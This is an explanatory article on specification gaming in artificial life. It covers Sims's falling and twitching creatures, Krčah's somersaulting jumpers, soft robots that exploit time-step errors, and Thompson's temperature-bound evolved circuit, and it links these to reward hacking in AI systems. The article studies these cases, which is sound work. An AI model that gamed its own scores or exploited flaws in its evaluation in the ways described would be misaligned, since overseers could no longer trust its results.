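# Specification gaming in artificial life: how evolved artifacts exploit the rules of their simulated worlds

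## Evolution in simulated worlds and what counts as gaming a specification

Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes built in software, hardware or chemistry. Much of the software work uses evolution. A program keeps a population of candidates, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The candidates can be computer programs, robot controllers or whole jointed bodies. Often a run produces roughly what the researcher hoped for, but sometimes it produces candidates that score well without doing what the researcher wanted. In 1994, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average ground speed, hoping they would walk, and got tall, rigid ones that scored well by falling over. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a specification without doing what its author intended. The term is easy to understand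 when there is a specification, but many artificial life worlds have no stated goal, and it is much less clear what the term could mean in those worlds.

### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection, and none of these depends on DNA. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, explains how a computer supplies all three. The genome is a data structure, such as a list of numbers. The computer copies it in memory, changes some of its elements at random, and selects which copies to keep. A search that works this way is called an evolutionary algorithm.

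Suppose a population consists of four robots with legs, simulated in a physics engine, a program that computes motion and collisions in small time steps. Each robot's genome holds three numbers: leg length, stride width and stepping rhythm. The evaluator (the code that runs a candidate and returns its score) simulates each robot for five seconds and measures how far its body moves. That distance is the fitness function, the automatic score that decides which candidates reproduce.

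Robot A shuffles 0.3 metres. Robot B takes a few real steps and covers 0.9 metres. Robot C hardly moves and scores 0.1. Robot D has legs 1.4 metres long but cannot walk on them, so it tips forward like a plank and its body lands 1.4 metres from where it started.

The algorithm deletes A and C, keeps B and D, and adds one altered copy of each. B's offspring walks slightly better and covers 1.0 metre. D's offspring has 1.6-metre legs and lands 1.6 metres away. The four scores are now 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.6, so the next round of deletion removes both walkers, and every later robot descends from one that fell over. Some genome might walk ten metres in the same five seconds, but the algorithm has deleted the lineage most likely to lead to it.

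The procedure worked correctly, but it only compared four numbers and did not account for the designer's wish for a walking robot. Real runs use far more candidates, and many algorithms occasionally let weaker ones reproduce. This slows a takeover of this kind, but selection still favors higher scores.

### Selection without a fitness function

A fitness function selects organisms by a set criterion, much as a horse breeder mates the fastest animals. Artificial life researchers also use implicit selection, in which nobody chooses which organisms reproduce. Organisms compete for something scarce in their world, such as processor time or memory for their genomes, and those that survive and copy themselves persist. The best-known example is Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that Thomas Ray described in 1991.

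Ray left out the fitness function because, he argued, organisms can never develop their own terms of selection if the simulator fixes them in advance. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) quotes his argument. He expected that organisms left free would find ways to exploit one another, and with them "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of", so he wanted some kinds of exploitation to evolve.

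Even in a world without a fitness function, the programmer's choices still have a large influence on which organisms reproduce. Thomas Miconi, who evolved creatures in simulated physics without a fitness function, argued that the programmer always designs some part of the reproductive process. Taylor thinks the extent of this depends on how a world's design separates organisms from their surroundings. In Tierra, Ray wrote the instruction language and the first program, and the operating system removed older programs whenever memory filled up. Avida, a system that grew out of Tierra, is a mixed case because its programs copy themselves but can speed up their copying by solving computational problems that the experimenter has chosen.

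### What open-ended evolution is supposed to be

Researchers usually omit a fitness function because they want open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new kinds of things instead of settling on one solution. In *Open-Ended Evolution*, their report on a workshop in York, Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016) give a similar loose definition but concede that the field agrees on little beyond it.

Much of the argument about open-ended evolution is over whether it requires only novelty or growing complexity as well. At York, Wolfgang Banzhaf held that unbounded novelty suffices, while Nathaniel Virgo described open-endedness in terms of organisms becoming more complex. Alastair Channon wanted complexity kept out of the definition, since otherwise nobody could ask whether open-ended evolution causes it. But he also thought novelty alone was too easy to achieve. A world that favours longer bit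 strings will produce new, better-adapted strings for as long as it runs, but the result would interest no one. He therefore proposed requiring a sustained rise in some measure of accumulated adaptive success.

Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) met the same problem three years later in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, where they proposed four categories of open-ended evolution: interesting new kinds of entities and interactions, improvements in the capacity to evolve, major transitions (in which separate individuals merge into a larger reproducing whole), and changes of meaning within a system. They reached no consensus on whether this was the best scheme, and admitted that the word "interesting" made the first category vague and subjective. Without that word, however, the category would have included a model from the same journal issue that generated endless new entities, all of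 them statistically much alike.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to make the idea exact by bringing in an observer who watches a sequence of artifacts and learns to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting the artifact at time T after seeing everything up to time t, and E for the average over chance. The system is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with

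E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that something harder to predict always lies ahead. It is learnable if, for any t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that a longer history always helps. An open-ended system is both. A television showing random noise fails, because the observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and novelty stops. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated random channels fails the other way, since earlier channels tell the observer nothing about the next one. What counts as interesting has moved into the choice of error measure, which belongs to the observer.

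This has not ended the dispute. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of open-endedness in populations of language models, attributes the difficulty to the way most definitions require researchers to list the relevant entities and dimensions beforehand, while an open-ended system produces novelty along dimensions nobody listed. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) still finds no rigorous definition in the literature and proposes one under which learning is open-ended if increasingly valuable performance keeps requiring new information at a rate that does not approach zero.

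Channon's growing bit strings, like the toppling robot, meet the stated criterion but miss what the researcher cared about. A definition of open-endedness is a kind of specification, and attempts to fix such definitions tend to reintroduce someone's judgement, either through the word "interesting" or through an observer's error measure. Researchers who remove the fitness function still have intentions, but they mostly leave them unwritten.

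### Specification gaming and where the flaw can lie

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, gives the standard definition: "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Its main example is a simulated robot arm meant to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna's public list, which had about 60 cases in 2020, reserves the term for clear hacks and leaves out solutions that are merely poor, such as Robot A, which shuffles 0.3 metres. Robot D fails in a different way, because you can't tell from its score that anything is wrong.

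Usage of the term "specification gaming" varies slightly. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, treat "reward hacking" as a synonym. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what happens during training and studies specification gaming in language models already in use. The broad sense is more convenient for work on evolution. An exploit is a particular behaviour that gains score or offspring through a flaw in the score or in the rules of the world.

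The flaw may be in the score itself. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that beat two families of supposedly optimal designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. According to Lehman and colleagues, nothing in the formal problem ruled out such a lens. Such a design is an unintended optimum, meaning that it scores at least as well as any intended solution but the designer would reject it.

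In other cases the score is reasonable and the flaw is in the rules of the simulated world. NERO, a 2005 video game, let players train evolving robots, for instance by putting up walls that the robots had to learn to go around. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them climb the walls. The developers had to fix the bug before the robots learned to go around.

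The test procedure can also be the weak point. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved small neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. They reassigned the objects every generation so that no network could inherit the answers. Some high-scoring networks nevertheless had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The score correctly rewarded eating food and avoiding poison, but the experiment always alternated the two, so a network could do well by treating each object as the opposite of the previous one. Randomising the order solved the problem.

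These are worth keeping apart because each needs a different repair. Dharna and colleagues use a coarser division, between flawed reward signals and insufficiently constrained environments, and call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the two together specify the task. Their example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing, and scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race. The same scoring rule would probably have caused no problem if the targets had been laid out differently.

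A case from chemistry is even harder to classify as a flaw in the score or in the simulated physics, because the same code served as both. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and they used the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

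### The robot that walked on its elbows

Some results that surprise their designers are not exploits. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) wanted a six-legged robot to recover quickly from damage by trying different gaits from a large collection. They built the collection with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that stores the best candidate found in each cell of a grid of features. The features were the shares of time that each of the six feet spent on the ground, in five steps from 0 to 1, which gives 5⁶ or 15,625 cells. The algorithm picks a stored gait at random, mutates a copy, simulates it, and finds its cell. It keeps the new gait if the cell is empty or if the new gait is faster than the one stored there. After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks of computing, the grid held some 13,000 gaits.

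One cell was reserved for a gait in which none of the robot's six feet ever touched the ground, and the team assumed it would stay empty. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulated robot filled it by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows.

This was a surprising but legitimate result. The researchers had asked for the fastest gait at every combination of foot contact, and they got one that moved the robot forward using a combination they had assumed would not work. A gait that needs no feet is also relevant to a project about broken legs. The gait did depend on the test leaving out the first few tenths of a second, when the robot was still turning over, but the team had excluded that period on purpose to judge the steady gait and not the starting position.

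Whether a behavior counts as gaming the specification depends on facts outside the score. *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks* (2020) reports another simulated six-legged robot that often flipped over and walked upside-down, and links the gait's viability to the shape of the model's legs, whose lower segments extend above the knee joints. If a physical robot lacked that shape, the gait would work only in simulation. A solution that depended on such a difference between simulation and reality, known as the reality gap, would look much more like an exploit.

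The designers' purpose matters at least as much. In another project that Lehman and colleagues recount, MAP-Elites searched for ways a robot arm could move a small box after the experimenters had disabled the gripper. They expected clumsy pushing, but the arm learned to strike the box in a way that forced the gripper open and made it close around the box. This is mechanically no less clever than elbow-walking, yet Lehman and colleagues describe it as undermining the experimenters' intent and group it with exploited bugs. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to separate undesirable solutions from admirable ones such as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled experts in 2016, and they place both on one spectrum. In practice, the test is whether the designer would keep the behaviour after seeing it and learning how it works.

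### Three levels of incentive, and worlds with no target

That test applies only if the designer wanted something specific. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, offer terms for cases where this is less clear. The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes for. The explicit incentives are the pressures the algorithm applies. Agent incentives are whatever drives the evolved agents, if they can learn. For the four made-up robots, the ideal objective was walking, the explicit incentive was distance, and there were essentially no agent incentives because the controllers were fixed.

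In a directed search like that one, the explicit incentive is usually a direct translation of the ideal objective, and specification gaming arises from errors in that translation. In open-ended search, Ecoffet and colleagues describe the explicit incentive as a speculative hypothesis about which creative forces might produce what the experimenter wants, along with many other things. They illustrate this with biological evolution, treated as if someone had set it up to produce beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which did not include intelligence, yet it produced humans. Human desires then diverged from reproduction. Hunger, for example, once kept people alive and now contributes to obesity. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that some of these gaps, which much AI safety research treats as failures, are worth having, since people who cared only about reproduction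 would have no use for justice or art.

Specification gaming may be possible even under implicit selection, where nobody sets a target. The explicit incentive in such a world is to persist, and anything that persists has fully met it, so nothing could be gamed if that incentive were the whole specification. But Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of environment as part of the task specification, which leaves room for calling it an exploit when organisms benefit from a flaw in the world's rules. Suppose a builder wrote a rule that organisms must use energy to move, but an arithmetic error lets some of them gain energy by trembling. They would spread, as the explicit incentive allows. The builder would still be right to call the trembling a bug, because the rules were meant to describe a world in which movement uses energy.

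A designer's unmet hopes are a weaker basis for calling a result specification gaming. Taylor notes that every run of Tierra eventually settled into a state where only neutral variations appeared. This fell short of the open-ended evolution Ray wanted, but the programs had not evaded any rule, and stagnation is closer to a poor solution than to a hack. The parasites that evolved in Tierra are a better test of what counts as gaming. They reproduced by using other programs' copying code, which Ray's rules permitted but his first program never did, and he counted them among his best results.

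## Virtual creatures that fell, twitched and vibrated instead of walking

Failures in a simulated world are easier to identify when the designer has written down a score and wants the world's rules to match ordinary physics. Karl Sims did both in the early 1990s, when he evolved three-dimensional creatures whose bodies and controllers changed together. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims 1994), a four-minute film, shows the successes, which swam, walked, jumped, followed a light or competed for a green cube. Another video contains outtakes of creatures that did well by what he called unexpected methods of cheating. Some of the creatures that he and his successors rejected exploited a careless score. Others moved using energy created by errors in the simulated physics.

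### Growing a creature from a graph

The creatures' bodies consisted of rectangular blocks connected by joints. The genome was a graph, a set of nodes with connections between them. Each node described one kind of block, giving its dimensions, the type of joint that attached it to its parent block, and how far that joint could bend. Each connection specified the next block's position, angle and scale. A node could connect to itself, so one description of a body segment could produce a chain of segments. Two connections from a body node to the same leg node produced a pair of legs.

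Each node also contained a small network that controlled its joint. Sensors supplied joint angles, contacts and, in some experiments, the direction of a light. Units between the sensors and the muscles could add, multiply, compare, store a value or produce a steady wave. The network's output acted as a force on the joint, up to a limit that grew with the cross-section of the blocks on either side. Because the network was part of the node, every copy of a leg had its own copy of the controller. A mutation could lengthen a block, add a node, redirect a connection or change a number in the network.

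Sims typically used populations of 300. The program simulated each creature, kept the best fifth, and filled the remaining places with their offspring. The higher a survivor scored, the more offspring it had. About 40 percent of the offspring had one parent and the rest had two. A hundred generations took around three hours on 32 processors of a Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer. Each run tended to settle on one way of moving, so Sims did many runs and inspected the best creature from each.

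### Speed from falling over

For movement on land, Sims added gravity, friction and a flat floor. He first scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and tall, rigid creatures scored highly by falling over. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, report that some of them somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

Height raised the score here, just as leg length did for the made-up Robot D. A heavy block on a two-metre pole that tips over and then lies still averages about 0.2 metres per second over the ten seconds, and one on a six-metre pole averages about 0.6. A crawler of the same size has to coordinate its joints and grip the floor to cover any distance.

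The simulated gravity worked correctly here, and a real pole would have fallen in much the same way. Every creature began its test with some potential energy because the program placed it upright. The flaw was that the score did not distinguish speed gained by falling from speed produced by the creature's muscles.

Sims responded by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed. The program ran the simulation with the muscles switched off and the friction removed until the creature's centre of mass reached a stable minimum height. A body that could not stand up by itself had therefore already fallen when measurement began. In principle, a tower on a broad base could stay standing and then tip itself over, so the settling period does not cancel the advantage of height for every body. But it was enough for Sims to get creatures that shuffled, hobbled, inched along or used legs. One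 kind rocked itself forward by wagging an appendage in the air, which Sims accepted because by "walking" he meant any kind of movement over land.

Height became a problem again when Sims had pairs of creatures compete for control of a cube. Some evolved to be exceptionally tall and won by falling onto the cube before the opponent could reach it. This time he used a formula that started taller creatures further back. Similarly, researchers who evolve gaits for simulated two-legged robots commonly get robots that throw themselves forward if they score only the distance covered.

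### One push, or one unfolding

Swimming creatures could not exploit falling, because Sims simulated water by turning gravity off and adding viscous resistance, but swimming was still difficult to score. Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000, using a commercial physics engine instead of his own, as they describe in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. At first they measured how far a creature's centre of mass moved during the test. Some runs produced swimmers that gave one strong thrust at the start and then coasted to a halt. These swimmers beat most of the random bodies in the early generations and took over the population. After that, there was often no easy mutation that led to repeated strokes.

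Sims had dealt with the same habit by giving more weight to speed in the last phase of the test. Taylor and Massey found that a similar score helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck fairly often. When the program measures distance over several slices of time, a creature has no reason to swim straight if movement in any direction counts, but rewarding only one direction requires someone to choose it.

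Other creatures started the test folded up and unfolded to one side, which shifted the centre of mass without swimming. Taylor and Massey tried other measures, such as the distance covered by the body part that moved least.

Both habits came from flaws in the score, but milder ones than the flaw behind the falling towers. A creature that kept swimming would have outscored the one-push swimmers and the unfolders, yet the population evolved those habits anyway. A longer test would have favoured steady swimmers more strongly, and Taylor and Massey used tests of between 10 and 50 simulated seconds. But they could never be sure that a creature would keep moving after the test ended, and longer tests made every generation slower.

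They also noticed a drawback to repairing scores in this way. A careful enough designer could presumably detect each unwanted behaviour and score it low, but they had built the system to produce creatures from a short, general description of what was wanted. With each added condition, they had to do more of the design themselves. Simple scores did sometimes produce what they wanted, including snakelike swimmers and others that moved like a corkscrew.

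### Why fast twitching gained energy

According to Lehman and colleagues, some of Sims's swimming creatures reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very quickly. The score was a reasonable measure of swimming, but the simulated physics was creating energy from nothing.

The cause was the way the program calculated each time step. Sims's simulator first used the simplest procedure, the Euler method, which multiplies each object's current velocity by the length of the step, dt, to get the change in position, and its current acceleration by dt to get the change in velocity. In effect, it assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant during the step. This is nearly true for slow, smooth motion but badly wrong for a limb that keeps reversing direction, and the errors do not cancel out.

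The effect is easiest to calculate for a weight on a spring, swinging back and forth without friction. Let x be its distance from the resting point, v its velocity and w its frequency in radians per second. The spring pulls the weight back with acceleration −w²x. Per unit of mass, the total energy is

E = ½(v² + w²x²),

and in reality it stays constant, since the weight only exchanges energy of motion for energy in the spring. One Euler step changes the position and velocity to

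x′ = x + v dt

v′ = v − w²x dt.

To find the new energy, square both and put them into the formula:

v′² = v² − 2w²xv dt + w⁴x² dt²

w²x′² = w²x² + 2w²xv dt + w²v² dt².

The two middle terms cancel when the lines are added. What remains is the old energy plus the same energy multiplied by w²dt², so

E′ = E × (1 + (w dt)²).

The factor is always greater than 1, so every step adds energy. Rosen obtains the same result in *The Failure of Naive Integration* and also explains it geometrically. On a plot of the weight's position against its velocity, with suitably scaled axes, the true motion is a circle whose radius depends on the energy. An Euler step follows the tangent at the current point, so it always ends slightly outside the circle. If the radius is r, the step has length r × w × dt, and by Pythagoras's theorem the new squared radius is r²(1 + (w dt)²), which is larger than r² by the same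 factor.

Suppose that dt is 0.01 seconds, so one simulated second takes 100 steps. A slow movement with w = 2 per second, or about one swing every three seconds, multiplies its energy by 1.0004 at each step. After 100 steps its energy has grown by about 4 percent, which nobody would notice. At ten times that frequency (w = 20, or about three swings a second), the factor per step is 1.04, and after 100 steps the energy is about 50 times what it was.

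Shorter steps reduce the energy gain but don't eliminate it. With dt halved to 0.005 seconds, the fast movement takes 200 steps to cover one second, and its energy grows about sevenfold. Durham University's *Harmonic motion*, a lecture on simulating a pendulum, states that the Euler method adds energy here at any step size, but that the same error can be small enough to control in problems without long oscillations. This is consistent with the behavior of Sims's simulator, which handled typical motion well but failed on fast motion.

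Water should have taken some of this energy away. In the model of water that Sims published, the resistance was proportional to velocity. If a drag term −cv is added to the spring's acceleration, the long-run factor per step becomes

1 − c dt + (w dt)²,

so energy accumulates only when w²dt is larger than c. Take c = 1 per second and dt = 0.01 seconds again. The movement at w = 2 now loses about 60 percent of its energy in a second, as a real one would. The movement at w = 20 still gains, and ends the second with 19 times the energy it started with. The boundary lies at w = 10. Below it the simulated water slows a limb down, and above it the integration error adds energy faster than the water can remove it.

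This toy model shows only why fast twitching was advantageous. It treats a creature's limbs as weights on springs and omits the limits that joints and muscles put on an oscillation's growth. It also leaves out anything that would turn surplus energy in a limb into movement through the water. The model does not explain why the twitching parts were small, although the rules that Sims published suggest a reason. Muscle strength grew with a block's cross-section and mass with its volume, so a block half as long, wide and high had a quarter of the strength and an eighth of the mass. The muscle could therefore give it twice the acceleration.

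By the time Sims published, the simulator used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and shortens the time step when the error is large. He warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that let energy leak in, even a rounding error. He added that evolution was an amusing, though perhaps not the most practical, way to debug a physics program.

### Collisions with one's own body

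The collision code had faults too. Lehman and colleagues report that when Sims selected for jumping, some creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error and threw them into the air "like impossibly-strong grasshoppers". Other creatures grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them, which worked because the simulated world did not conserve momentum properly. A real body can't move itself this way, because a push on one part comes with an equal and opposite push on another.

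These were flaws in the simulated physics, so a better scoring rule would not have helped. Sims scored jumpers by the greatest height above the ground that the lowest part of the body reached. This is a sensible measure of a jump, but a creature thrown upwards by a collision error also scores highly on it. Sims had to correct the code, after which creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

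Taylor and Massey had similar trouble even though they used a professionally written physics engine. They advanced their simulation in steps of 0.05 seconds and limited the forces on joints, but some creatures still evolved to move so violently that the engine could not keep their parts together. Numerical errors built up until the creature appeared to explode, with its parts flying off in random directions. An exploded creature's score is meaningless, so they made the program end a creature's test if the engine gave too many warnings or if the program detected impossibly high speeds.

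A later version of the same engine was much more stable. But after trying other engines, Taylor and Massey thought that all of them had weaknesses in some situations and that evolution would almost inevitably run into those weaknesses. They expected any system of this kind to need checks like theirs.

### Jumpers that grew tall, then turned upside down

Peter Krčah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, wanted creatures that would jump as high as possible. Lehman and colleagues, including Krčah, describe two versions of the score he used. The first was the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. Many of the results were creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, as he wanted. But some runs produced tall towers that stood still and scored well.

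This score is flawed because it includes the height of a creature's centre of gravity before it jumps. If a 15-centimetre creature's centre of gravity is halfway up, it starts at 7.5 centimetres, and a 7-centimetre jump brings it to 14.5. A motionless column 30 centimetres tall scores 15. Sims's settling period would have made no difference, since a motionless column has already settled.

Krčah then changed the score to measure how far from the ground each creature's initially lowest block got. A motionless tower would now score almost nothing, because its bottom block stays where it is. In the new experiments, some creatures improved on the earlier jumps by nearly a factor of ten. They were also extremely tall, and when Krčah watched them, he saw that they were not jumping.

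Each creature had a few large blocks, something like a head, on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test, it kicked the foot of its pole off the ground and began to fall head first. As the head went down, the body turned over and the foot swung up. The program was tracking the foot block, so the creature got a high score for turning upside down.

Both versions of the score were flawed. The first counted a creature's standing height as part of its jump. The second removed that advantage but tracked only a single block, on the wrong assumption that the rest of the body had to rise with it. If a pole 70 centimetres long ends up balanced on its head, its foot is 70 centimetres above the floor, ten times the height of the earlier jumps. The heavy head supplies the energy by falling, and a longer pole scores higher, so the second version still favoured tall bodies, but for a different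 reason.

Sims's measure of jumping looks almost the same as Krčah's second score, which chose the lowest block at the start and kept measuring it even after the creature turned over. If Sims's program instead identified the lowest part again at every moment, its measure would have excluded both the tower and the somersault. A tower's lowest part never leaves the ground, and after a somersault the lowest part is the head, which is on the floor.

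Krčah recognised the somersault only by looking at the creatures, because a tenfold improvement in the numbers is what a researcher hopes to see after correcting a score.

### Soft robots that shook themselves across the floor

In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues asked why evolved creatures had not become obviously more complex or more natural than those Sims had produced nearly twenty years earlier. They suspected that rigid blocks were part of the reason, so they built robots from small soft cubes, or cells. The standard robot had room for 1,000 cells in a cube ten cells wide. Of the four materials, two acted as muscle, each swelling and shrinking by 20 percent of its volume, one expanding as the other contracted. The other two were passive, one soft and one stiff.

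The genome was a small network that took a cell's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and determined whether the cell existed and what it was made of. Neighbouring cells have similar coordinates, so the network tended to produce large patches of one material, somewhat like tissues. Cheney and colleagues evolved 30 robots at a time for 1,000 generations, and scored each one by how far its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. The resulting robots galloped, inched along or pulled themselves forward, and the scientists they challenged to design a faster one by hand failed.

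Lehman and colleagues, including Cheney, describe a fault in the simulator that is not mentioned in the published reports of the experiments. It arose from an attempt to save computing time. Simulating soft material takes a lot of computation, and longer time steps reduce it, so the simulator estimated how long a step it could use for each robot. It estimated that robots with more cells were less stable and needed shorter steps, so it gave robots with few cells long ones.

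Some robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the simulation's time steps longer. The cells at the bottom could then be above the floor at the end of one step and inside it at the end of the next, without the program detecting a collision in between. The physics engine pushed these cells back up, giving the robot energy that had not come from its muscles. The robot bounced up, sank into the floor again and received another push. As it vibrated in this way, it drifted quickly across the ground.

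If the floor pushes back like a spring, the length of the time step strongly affects how much energy a cell can gain by hitting it. A real ball that lands on a spring loses speed as it compresses the spring, and gets that energy back on the way up. A simulated cell can sink into the floor in a single step, before the spring has slowed it at all. If it ends up at depth d in a spring of stiffness k, it can gain as much as ½kd² on the way out without having lost any energy on the way in. A cell that falls at one metre per second sinks up to 1 millimetre in a step of a thousandth of a second and up to 10 millimetres in a step of a hundredth. Because the energy depends on the square of the depth, the longer step allows a gain up to a hundred times as large.

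As with the twitching swimmers, the flaw was in the simulated physics, but this time the error arose at the floor rather than in the limbs. The robot was scored on distance and did cover it in the simulation, but a physical copy would have got no such help from the floor. This matters particularly in this line of work because researchers had already used the same simulator to design a soft robot that they then built and ran in a pressure chamber.

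The surplus in the Euler formula depends on w multiplied by dt. Sims's swimmers gained by raising w, the speed of their own movements. The soft robots could also change dt, the time step, because the simulator chose it based on the number of cells in the body. Any mutation that removed cells therefore made the simulation of that robot less accurate.

Cheney and colleagues did accept one bouncing gait, which they call Jitter. In it, a long robot moves forward by bouncing its back section up and down, and muscle cells provide the push. Someone who saw only a video might find it hard to tell this gait from the exploit, because the two differ in where the energy comes from.

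Some of the published experiments also penalized larger robots. The program multiplied the distance travelled by the share of the 1,000 places left empty, so a robot with 400 cells kept 60 percent of its score and one with four cells would have kept 99.6 percent. There were sound reasons for the penalty, which Cheney and colleagues compare to the effort an animal spends carrying weight. But in a simulator that also gave small bodies longer time steps, it would have been a second advantage for the shrunken robots.

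Lehman and colleagues report that the team made three changes. They increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, which drained energy from the vibration. They raised the minimum size of a robot, so that a body could no longer shrink to the few cells that gave the longest time steps. And they adjusted the calculation of the time step so that cells sank less far into the floor. Only the third change addresses the error itself. The minimum size also rules out very small robots that might have moved by muscle alone, and the extra damping also slows robots that hop without exploiting the error.

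## Evolved circuits that used the physics of their hardware

Sims's creatures drew energy from errors in his simulator, which he could fix by correcting the code. Adrian Thompson and Paul Layzell, both at the University of Sussex, tested every candidate in the real world, and both still got circuits that depended on effects nobody had designed in. A computer stored and mutated the genomes, which is why Lehman and colleagues count such work as digital evolution, but the evaluator set up each candidate as a physical circuit and measured its output.

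### Telling two tones apart without a clock

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire at any time. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, each able to compute a simple logical function, such as AND, of signals from its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner. The genome was the 1,800 bits of configuration memory that set what those 100 cells did and how they connected. Thompson (1995) had already proposed using configuration bits as the genome for robot controllers.

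The circuit received a square wave, a voltage that jumps between high and low, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. It had to output a steady 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the wave against a clock or filter it with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided no clock, resistors or capacitors. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times faster than the waves repeat, and many people thought 100 such cells could not tell the two frequencies apart.

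Each test consisted of five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while an electronic integrator added up the output voltage. If R₁ is the total reading for the 1 kHz bursts and R₁₀ the total for the 10 kHz bursts, then

fitness = |k₁R₁ − k₁₀R₁₀| / 10,

where k₁ and k₁₀ are calibration constants. Because of the absolute value, either tone could be the one that produced the high output.

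To remove an exploit, Thompson chose constants that gave a plain wire from input to output a score of zero. Such a wire is useless for this task, because a square wave is high half the time at any frequency, so the integrator's totals for the two tones should be equal. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two tones. Thompson's constants imply that its readings for a wire differed by about 0.7 percent. Without the correction, that difference gave wires a score above zero, and the search got stuck on them.

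The population had 50 members, each test took five seconds, and the run lasted two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation output a constant 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 1,100, it output a steady 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the other tone. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson saw no further change up to generation 5,000. He took the circuit he analysed from that generation.

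### Disconnected cells that still mattered

To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson first removed from its diagram everything that had no path to the output. About half of the diagram remained. A program then picked cells at random and held their outputs constant, keeping them that way if the score did not fall. This left 32 cells whose outputs could not be held constant without lowering the score.

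Several of these cells had no connected path to the output. Fixing most of them only added occasional stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. But fixing one severely degraded the circuit, even though no neighbouring cell used the result it computed. Thompson thought such cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip's case was at about 31 ± 5 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At both temperatures, the output for one of the two tones was wrong a small fraction of the time, so performance declined gradually outside the original range. Lehman and colleagues say that the circuit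 worked only in the temperature conditions of the lab, which is true only of perfect performance.

When Thompson moved the circuit to a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent because it was fitted to its original patch of silicon. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new corner, and just 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Gordon and Bentley report in their review *On Evolvable Hardware* that the design did not transfer to a different chip either.

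### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Layzell wanted hardware that was easier to study than a commercial FPGA, where test equipment can reach only a small region. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes the board he built, which uses computer-controlled switches to connect whatever components the researcher plugs in. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes his attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave by itself, from ten transistors. Conventional oscillators get their timing from a capacitor, and Layzell wanted to do without one.

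Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave selection nothing to work with. Layzell added a reward for the strength of the output, even if the output was just noise:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25 kHz − |25 kHz − f|).

Here a is the average amplitude, f the average frequency, k a constant, and f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies among 20 readings taken over two milliseconds. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when f is exactly 25 kHz. Below 60 Hz, a circuit was scored only on the amplitude term, because Layzell did not want to mistake the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, which came from outside the circuit, for oscillation.

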